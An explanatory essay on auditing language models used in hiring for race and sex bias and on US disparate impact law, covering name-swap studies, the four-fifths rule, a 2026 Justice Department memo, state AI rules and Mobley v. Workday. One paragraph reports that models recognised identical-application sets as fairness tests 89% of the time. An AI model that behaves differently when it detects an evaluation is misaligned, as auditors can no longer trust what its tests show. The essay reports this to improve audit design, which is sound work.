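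Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no answers between Black and white names was 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rewording the instructions didn't change the gap between groups.

In a ranking of four candidates, being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. The paper's title emphasizes this difference, but its margin of error includes zero. It is safer to conclude that order mattered about as much as any demographic signal, and perhaps more. An auditor can keep order from affecting the measured gap between groups by placing each group in every position equally often, but this doesn't protect an applicant who happens to be listed last.

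These results make format a less likely explanation for the conflicting audits, but they don't rule it out. The main comparison of formats was so imprecise that it could have missed a reversal as large as the one in the charity study. Vohra and Ravikiran also let models give tied ranks, which the original study may have handled differently. They suspect that forcing a strict order produces some of the effect.

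A scheduling error in Vohra and Ravikiran's own study shows that audits can also mistake differences in application quality for discrimination. Reworded prompts at first seemed to create a penalty of about 0.4 points on the five-point scale for Black names. But the schedule had accidentally given those names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original prompt, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications, the penalty almost disappeared.

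Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Given four identical applications under four names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards to say in their own words what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties between names are not clear evidence of a hidden preference. Either the identical content or the models' recognition of the test could have produced the ties, because the content was always identical when the test was obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran relied instead on sets of applications that varied in quality, rotating the names so that every group had strong and weak applications equally often. Models recognised only 2% of those sets as tests.

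Medical audits have also been only partly reassuring. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on cases of patients in pain, and none of the 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was significant after correction. But the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. In a smaller study of four models, they could not exclude racial or sex differences of about 20 points in opioid decisions. They describe their result as no detected difference, "not proof of none".

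### Adding a real company

Vohra and Ravikiran used very short prompts, and an employer's prompt is likely to say more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with a short hiring prompt that told models not to discriminate, and found very small gaps. They then added the name of a real company, such as Meta or General Motors, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompt still included the warnings against discrimination.

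Telling a model to be fair has had uneven results elsewhere too. In the mortgage study, adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated the average approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60%. The best of several instructions that Huijzer and Chen tried reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 27%. An employer can point to such an instruction to show that it asked for fairness, but it still has to test the model's decisions.

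Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's hidden states. They ran the model on texts about two groups, averaged the hidden states for each, and took the difference as a direction linked to race or sex. Then, while the model judged applicants, they moved every hidden state to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. Leaving out a rescaling step, the edit is

new state = v + (m − v·u) × u

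Here v is the original hidden state and u is the direction, scaled to a length of one. The product v·u measures how far the state lies along that direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose texts about white people average 3 on this measure and texts about Black people average −1, so m is 1. An applicant at 2.6 moves down to 1, one at −0.5 moves up to 1, and the rest of each hidden state is unchanged. Tripathy and Buckmann had exaggerated a similar direction to see whether doing so could reverse a mortgage decision, whereas this edit removes the differences between applicants along the direction.

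The edit reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. Scores on a broad test of knowledge dropped by less than half a point for two models, and by 1 to 3.7 points for the Gemma 3 models. The edit also reduced gaps when the only signal was membership of an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, rather than at Georgetown or Emory. Since the direction used in the edit came from unrelated texts about race, this is fairly good evidence that the models were reacting to the race the college suggested, not just to its prestige.

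An employer that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't make this edit, because it requires altering the model's calculations. The edit also could help a woman with a career break only if the model marks her down because the break suggests that she is a woman, rather than for the break itself.

### What it takes to repeat a decision

Auditing a keyword rule requires no sample-size calculation, because a single run shows exactly whom it rejects. If the rule rejects everyone with a career break, changing applicants' names would produce no gap, but anyone reading the keyword list would immediately see the phrase responsible. A language model has no such list, so its auditor has to guess which signals to vary.

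An auditor can rerun a model enough times to test a single application. If the model accepts the captain of the women's rugby team 50% of the time, and 60% of the time without the word "women's", about 400 runs of each version should be enough to detect the difference. That would be strong evidence about her own case, which an experiment on human recruiters can't provide.

To run that test, someone needs the exact version of the model, the full prompt and the settings, including temperature and whether the model reasons before it answers. They also need any other candidates' applications in the same request, and the application as the model received it, since software may have cut or rearranged it. Roy and colleagues found little or no bias by race or Indian caste when they changed names in tests of four models. They argue that an audit should cover the whole configuration, not just the model.

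Companies retire model versions quickly. Keita and colleagues had to leave GPT-3.5 out of their follow-up because OpenAI had retired it, so nobody can now separate the effects of names and wording on its salary estimates. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep a copy for as long as it likes, but one that rents a model can use a version only for as long as the supplier offers it.

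A rejected applicant usually has only her résumé and the rejection. She could pay to use the same model and guess the prompt, but even a paragraph about company culture in the prompt can create a gap in results or change its size. The employer could therefore fairly object that she had tested a different system. The employer has everything needed for a proper test but may prefer not to know the result. A court can order it to hand over the prompt, as the court in the humanities case did with Fox's, but the model may no longer be available by then.

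### What a null result leaves open

If an employer tests its exact system with several thousand pairs and finds no gap between Black and white names, it can reasonably conclude that those names have little average effect on those applications. But an average can hide effects that cancel out. If the model favours women by three points for nursing jobs and men by three points for engineering jobs, the average gap in a test with equal numbers of each job type will be zero.

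The result also covers only the signal that the auditor changed. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. A model whose answers don't change with the name Lakisha may still respond to African American English or to a degree from Howard.

The result also does not carry over to a different use. A test on promotions is weak evidence about layoffs, and a test with a short prompt is weak evidence about the same model after someone adds a page about the company. Employers change their prompts often and may not think to repeat an audit when they add a paragraph.

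Name tests have the most trouble detecting proxies that stay the same in both files, such as a career break. Gaebler and colleagues describe a system that deletes names and pronouns before it judges anyone. It would pass every name test but could still respond to anything else in the file that suggests race or sex. When they deleted those details from the real teaching applications, differences in selection rates between groups barely changed, and software could still predict applicants' race and sex from what remained.

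Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring software company Eightfold, compared nine language models with their company's own product on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs. Their software removed names and other personal details first, so swapping names would not have changed the models' scores. Even so, with eight of the nine language models, the racial group with the lowest selection rate was selected less than 80% as often as the group with the highest. For GPT-4o, the rates were 59% for Native American candidates and 77% for Asian candidates, while the rates for Black and white candidates were less than three points apart. The groups differed in experience and in the jobs they applied for, so these figures can't show how much of the difference in selection rates came from qualifications and how much from proxies for race.

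## Disparate impact, which judges outcomes without proof of intent

An applicant can begin a disparate impact claim with selection rates like those Anzenberg and colleagues measured, even though such rates can't show whether a model used proxies for race. She doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted to exclude her group or that the model relied on a protected trait. If a hiring method rejects women at a much higher rate than men and the employer can't justify the method, the employer may be liable regardless of what caused the gap. A model's opacity should therefore matter much less than in a claim of intentional discrimination, provided the applicant can get the selection rates and the law still lets her use them.

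### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a company with a history of open racial discrimination, required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse requirements that worked as "built-in headwinds" against a group, because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives.

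In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the other workers mostly white. The Court held that this contrast was not enough, that plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice responsible, and that they also had to persuade the judge that the employer's justification failed. Congress reversed the rule about justification in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the doctrine into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department memo that argues for narrowing the doctrine, describes the resulting steps:

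1. The applicant proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that an equally effective alternative would have less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

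Suppose a woman challenges the warehouse manager's keyword rule by showing that "career break" eliminates many more women than men. She doesn't have to prove why the manager put the phrase on the list. The manager must then prove that recent experience matters for leading a shift. If the manager does, the applicant might propose a short refresher course instead of the rule.

The humanities grantees could not have relied on the disparate impact doctrine. Title VII covers employment, Title VI of the same act covers programmes that receive federal money but not the agency that awards it, and an equal protection claim under the Constitution requires proof of a discriminatory purpose.

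### The four-fifths rule and a significance test

Suppose a warehouse chain asks a model "Is this a good fit?" about each of 500 applicants. The model outputs "yes" for 120 of the 300 men (40%) and 60 of the 200 women (30%).

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under it, agencies ordinarily infer a disparate impact only if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 30 / 40 = 0.75, so the model fails the test.

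A significance test measures how easily chance could have produced the gap. The model accepted 180 of the 500 applicants, or 36%. If sex made no difference, the gap between the two rates would typically vary around zero by

√(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/300 + 1/200)) = 0.044

The standard deviation of the gap is 4.4 percentage points. The actual gap of 10 points is 2.3 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. Courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

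The two methods can disagree, as the table shows.

| Applicants | Men accepted | Women accepted | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 of 30 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 120 of 300 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 4,000 of 10,000 (40%) | 3,800 of 10,000 (38%) | 0.95 | 2.9 |

With 50 applicants, the model fails the four-fifths rule, but accepting two more women would have closed the gap. With 20,000 applicants, it passes easily, although the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the gaps that auditors have found in language models are about this size, two percentage points. With the same gap, the model would fail the rule if it accepted very few people, for example 5% of men and 3% of women, a ratio of 0.6.

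Courts don't have to follow either method. In a 1988 case about a Texas bank, four Supreme Court justices noted that judges had used the four-fifths rule only as a rule of thumb, and they declined to name a decisive number of standard deviations. In their view, the disparity must be large enough to suggest that the practice caused it.

Neither calculation uses the prompt, the model version or the model's reasons. An outsider with a list of each applicant's sex and result could do both by hand.

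### Why the doctrine covers discretion

For 17 years after *Griggs*, the Supreme Court applied disparate impact only to tests and other fixed criteria. Clara Watson, a Black employee of the Fort Worth Bank, challenged promotion decisions that relied on supervisors' judgment. She had sought four promotions, and white supervisors had given each of them to a white candidate. The bank had about 80 employees and no formal criteria for promotion. Someone had apparently told Watson that a teller's job involved "a lot of money ... for blacks to have to count". The lower courts ruled that she could challenge a discretionary system only by proving intent to discriminate.

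In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), all eight participating justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that disparate impact analysis can apply to subjective employment decisions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that otherwise employers could largely nullify *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power could have kept its diploma requirement and its test, added a brief interview, and called the whole system subjective, while giving the test almost as much weight as before. O'Connor added that supervisors may act on stereotypes they are unaware of, which a search for intent would miss. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the bank's promotions had a disparate impact.

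An employer who replaces a word list with the question "Is this a good fit?" also replaces a fixed criterion with discretion. *Watson* is therefore the best legal answer to the laundering argument. Under Premise 4, liability often depends on showing reliance on a protected trait, but a disparate impact case doesn't require that.

A model's judgments may be easier to challenge in court than those of the bank's supervisors. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotions, partly because thousands of local managers had used their own discretion in different ways. If every branch uses the same model and prompt, the applicants have a common method to challenge.

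The justices in *Watson* disagreed about how an employer could defend its use of discretion. O'Connor and three others thought discretion would often be easier to justify than a standardised test, since qualities such as tact and good judgment matter in many jobs but are hard to measure. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for three justices, warned that employers who could escape liability with "vague, inoffensive-sounding subjective criteria" would stop trying to build neutral ones. "Good fit" is an example of such a criterion. The 1991 Act adopted Blackmun's position that the employer must prove its justification, but did not define "job related" or "business necessity".

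### A decision that nobody can take apart

O'Connor's opinion also required plaintiffs to isolate the practice they blame for a disparity. Swisher considers this unrealistic when software uses a hundred features, because the disparity may come from their interaction rather than from any single one. Isolating the practice seems even harder with a language model, which has no list of features.

The 1991 Act has an exception that may solve this problem. If an applicant shows that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A model's judgment of a complete résumé seems to qualify, but a keyword rule normally would not, because anyone can test "career break" and "part-time" separately.

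An applicant may not need the exception. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as a specific practice in Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday. Workday objected that the tools varied from customer to customer, but Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged a common component that discriminated. She did not ask him to name a feature. Her ruling addressed only what a complaint must contain, and Mobley will need to show more at trial.

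The exception is less useful when a model is only one stage of hiring. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. A keyword filter passes 600 men and 450 women, and the model then accepts half of each group, leaving 300 men and 225 women. The women's overall selection rate is 0.75 times the men's, but a woman who blames the model will lose, because the keyword filter caused the gap. If the employer recorded who passed each stage, she has to analyse the stages separately. If a recruiter combined the model's score with personal impressions and recorded only the final choice, she has a good argument for challenging the whole process.

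An employer might reply that a model's elements can be separated, because an expert could resubmit every application without its career breaks and measure the difference. An applicant whose expert has run that test has identified the practice and doesn't need the exception. But if only the employer can run it, a judge might decide that the elements are separable in principle and that she has failed to separate them. She has a stronger claim to the exception if the employer can't run the test either.

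### Justifying the model and proposing another

Employers have often defended tests with validation studies, which check whether people with higher scores do better work. An employer could validate a model this way, but it would know little about the work of people the model rejected and would have to repeat the study after changing the model or the prompt. It also could not easily explain why someone with a low score would be a worse shift lead. Under a strict reading of business necessity, the model's opacity therefore counts against the employer.

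The Office of Legal Counsel proposes a much weaker standard. It argues that selection methods are presumptively job-related and that only irrational or arbitrary ones, with no plausible connection to the job, can create liability. An employer could probably meet that standard by pointing to a prompt about fitness for the job, while the manager who banned "career break" would at least have to defend banning that phrase. If courts accept the memo's standard, a vague prompt will again be legally safer for employers than a written rule.

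Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, object that this contradicts the statute and Supreme Court precedent. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decisions, and they fear the memo would give employers wide freedom to use untested AI tools.

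The applicant has the burden of producing an alternative. Language models make this easier in one respect. Her expert could replace "Is this a good fit?" with a prompt that lists the four things a shift lead needs, run both prompts on the same applications, and compare the selection rates. With older software, the expert might have had to build and train another system. But the applicant would still need access to the applications, and she would have to show that the new prompt served the employer equally well. If the employer never defined "good fit," she has no standard for measuring that. Her expert could have experienced managers rate a sample of applications without seeing names, then check which prompt agrees with them more often.

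### Whether the doctrine makes employers count by race

New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion, and white candidates did better than the others. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a separate opinion that disparate impact doctrine puts "a racial thumb on the scales" by requiring employers to evaluate racial outcomes and act on them.

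The Office of Legal Counsel bases its constitutional argument on that opinion. It argues that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so. Almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, the argument goes, so an employer who fears liability will be tempted to consider race in order to even out its numbers. The office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way of exposing probable intentional discrimination.

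In their reply, the former EEOC leaders say that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion and that the majority had already reconciled the two kinds of claim. They add that Title VII was never only about motive, since its 1964 text also forbids practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities because of a protected trait. They also say the memo cites no evidence that employers respond with race-based decisions. That last point goes too far, because New Haven made such a decision. But one city is little evidence about employers in general, and the firefighters denied promotions there won their case.

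The memo also relies on recent redistricting decisions. It quotes a June 2026 Supreme Court order in *Allen v. Milligan*, an Alabama case, on resolving a tension with "our colorblind Constitution", and inserts "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" into the quotation in square brackets. The former officials say that *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the memo also cites, arose in a fundamentally different setting. They are right that neither case dealt with hiring, but the current Court may well be receptive to the comparison.

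Anyone who tunes a prompt faces this dispute. Suppose the warehouse chain finds two prompts that pick equally good shift leads, and one accepts more Black applicants. Under the 1991 Act, the chain can be liable if it refuses to switch to that prompt. The majority in *Ricci* wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. But the Office of Legal Counsel treats even race-neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. By the memo's reasoning, a manager who picks a prompt because it selects more women is discriminating on purpose, just as a manager who keeps one because it selects the fewest is.

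The chain could try to avoid the problem by choosing prompts only for their accuracy and never checking the results by race, but it would then not know how its model's judgments affected different racial groups. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo can complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias. Without such testing, someone might still notice the problem by reading a written rule, but with a model the results may be the only sign of it.

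### What the federal government has changed

Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, sought to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a statute, so this one's effect varies by area of law.

In a rule published on 10 December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded the parts of its Title VI regulations that covered unintended effects in programmes that receive federal money. It reasoned that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. Private plaintiffs lost little, because the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that they could not sue to enforce those regulations. The department mainly gave up its own power to enforce them against, for example, a police force with a skewed screening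 model.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a lending rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on 22 April 2026. The rule removed the "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact, from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and added restrictions on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center traces the effects test to 1977 and says that courts, Congress and regulators had consistently accepted it. A rejected borrower can still argue that the statute itself covers effects, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But her case is much weaker without the regulation.

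Disparate impact claims have firmer legal support in housing, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them. Swisher cites *Huskey v. State Farm*, in which a judge let such a claim proceed in 2023 over software that processed insurance claims. That judge also ruled only on allegations.

In employment, the main change is a 9 June 2026 memo from the Office of Legal Counsel to the EEOC's chair. In it, the Office weakens the employer's burden and calls for stricter proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, as well as specific evidence of an equally effective alternative. It also declares the EEOC's existing approach unconstitutional, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department announced that businesses could use aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores without fear of violating Title VII merely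 because groups had different results.

The memo doesn't bind courts. Husch Blackwell advises employers that the memo doesn't amend Title VII or override Supreme Court precedent, that private plaintiffs can still sue, and that state agencies can still enforce their own laws. So a rejected applicant keeps her federal claim but has probably lost the federal government's help in pursuing it. That is a serious loss, because an agency can demand records from an employer before anyone has enough evidence to sue.

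### State rules

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also requires employers to give notice when they use AI for these decisions, and bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group.

The amendment does not define "proxy", so judges will have to choose a meaning. If association with a protected group is enough, almost any scoring by zip code in a segregated city is unlawful. If the employer must intend to target a group, the ban does not cover an employer who uses zip codes only to find workers with short commutes. The ban works well against written rules, because an inspector can check them for zip codes. An employer who uses a language model can delete the zip code from every application, but an applicant's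 school and previous workplaces may reveal the same neighbourhood. An applicant who wanted to challenge the use of those clues would have to rely on the broader ban on discriminatory effects.

California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to software that makes or assists employment decisions, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count for or against it in court. The record-keeping requirement may be the most useful part for applicants, though an expert might still be unable to rerun a decision if the employer saved the model's answer but not the model itself.

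In the same month, December 2025, New Jersey went the opposite way from the Justice Department. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted rules that spell out disparate impact claims under the state's Law Against Discrimination, including claims about automated tools.

Colorado's legislature passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess their systems' impact. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. In 2025 legislators postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and further revision was expected, so the duties now in force may differ from the 2024 text.

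### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley's case is the main test of whether private claims can fill the gap. He alleges that Workday's tools rejected him because of his race, age and disability. His résumé listed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and a graduation year of 1995. He says he was turned down for a job at Hewlett Packard that matched the contract work he was already doing there. Another rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. No court has yet found any of this to be true or decided that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits".

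So far, the case is not about a language model. Lin's 2024 order describes machine learning and personality tests, and lawyers describing the later rulings name products that match applicants' skills to jobs and suggest candidates. The legal questions would be much the same for a language model, but findings about Workday's software would not show how a language model behaves.

Workday argued that it was only a software supplier, not an employer. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in July 2024. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that customers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. Lin saw no difference between delegating that job to software and to a person.

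Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew. Lin reasoned that if the supplier could not be liable as an agent either, it seemed that nobody would be. The supplier would have laundered its discrimination through unknowing employers. Lin's reading of the statute prevents this by allowing the supplier to be held liable as an agent.

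She also said that a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and rejected everyone over forty, because the maker would have taken no part in choosing. The supplier of a general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. When the warehouse manager asks a chatbot about "good fit", the chatbot does take part in choosing, but its supplier may never have agreed to screen applicants for her. The manager's company would be liable whether or not the supplier was an agent.

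Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Workday's awareness of the tools' effects was not enough to show intent. Lin left him free to ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerged.

In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed on a preliminary basis for a nationwide group of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system. Sellers reports that, according to court filings, Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The EEOC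 had earlier supported Mobley, citing guidance on AI and disparate impact that it later deleted.

Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Judge Lin held in March 2026 that it does, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). A higher court could still disagree with her and end the largest part of the case without examining the software.

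The March ruling also dismissed a disability claim by an applicant with cancer and asthma. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the complaint had not alleged that the tools could detect those conditions. The revised complaint alleged that such tools can infer illness from proxies like medical leave. Lin let that claim continue on 22 June, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood recount in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. But she ruled on whether the plaintiffs had permission to add the allegation, not on whether Workday's tools infer illness this way.

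On the same day, she held that Workday could be directly liable under California law for screening it allegedly ran from its California headquarters, even when the applicants lived elsewhere. The plaintiffs would not have to prove a case against each customer to hold Workday liable. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it.

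The most serious obstacle so far is limited access to evidence. The plaintiffs suing Workday wanted the results of its bias tests, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the results, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. She also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning the tests' existence in a public fact sheet. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, conclude that companies should have lawyers direct their bias tests. A company that follows this advice can advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the findings secret.

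The plaintiffs also wanted data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers, which they need for even a simple comparison of selection rates. Beeler refused to order Workday to produce it because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from its customers. Some of those customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work out a solution. She ordered Workday to produce its own workforce reports, since Workday uses the same tools itself, but data on one company's staff can show little about applicants to thousands of others.

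The plaintiffs will need more than those numbers to prove causation. Mobley's hundred rejections were enough for a complaint, but at trial Workday can argue that its customers wanted different things or that the rejected applicants were less qualified. The plaintiffs will need records of applicants' qualifications, race, age and disability, and many applicants never disclose a disability. If the software had used a keyword rule, they would still have needed most of this evidence, including who applied and whom the rule rejected, although they could have worked out the rejections themselves from the keyword list.
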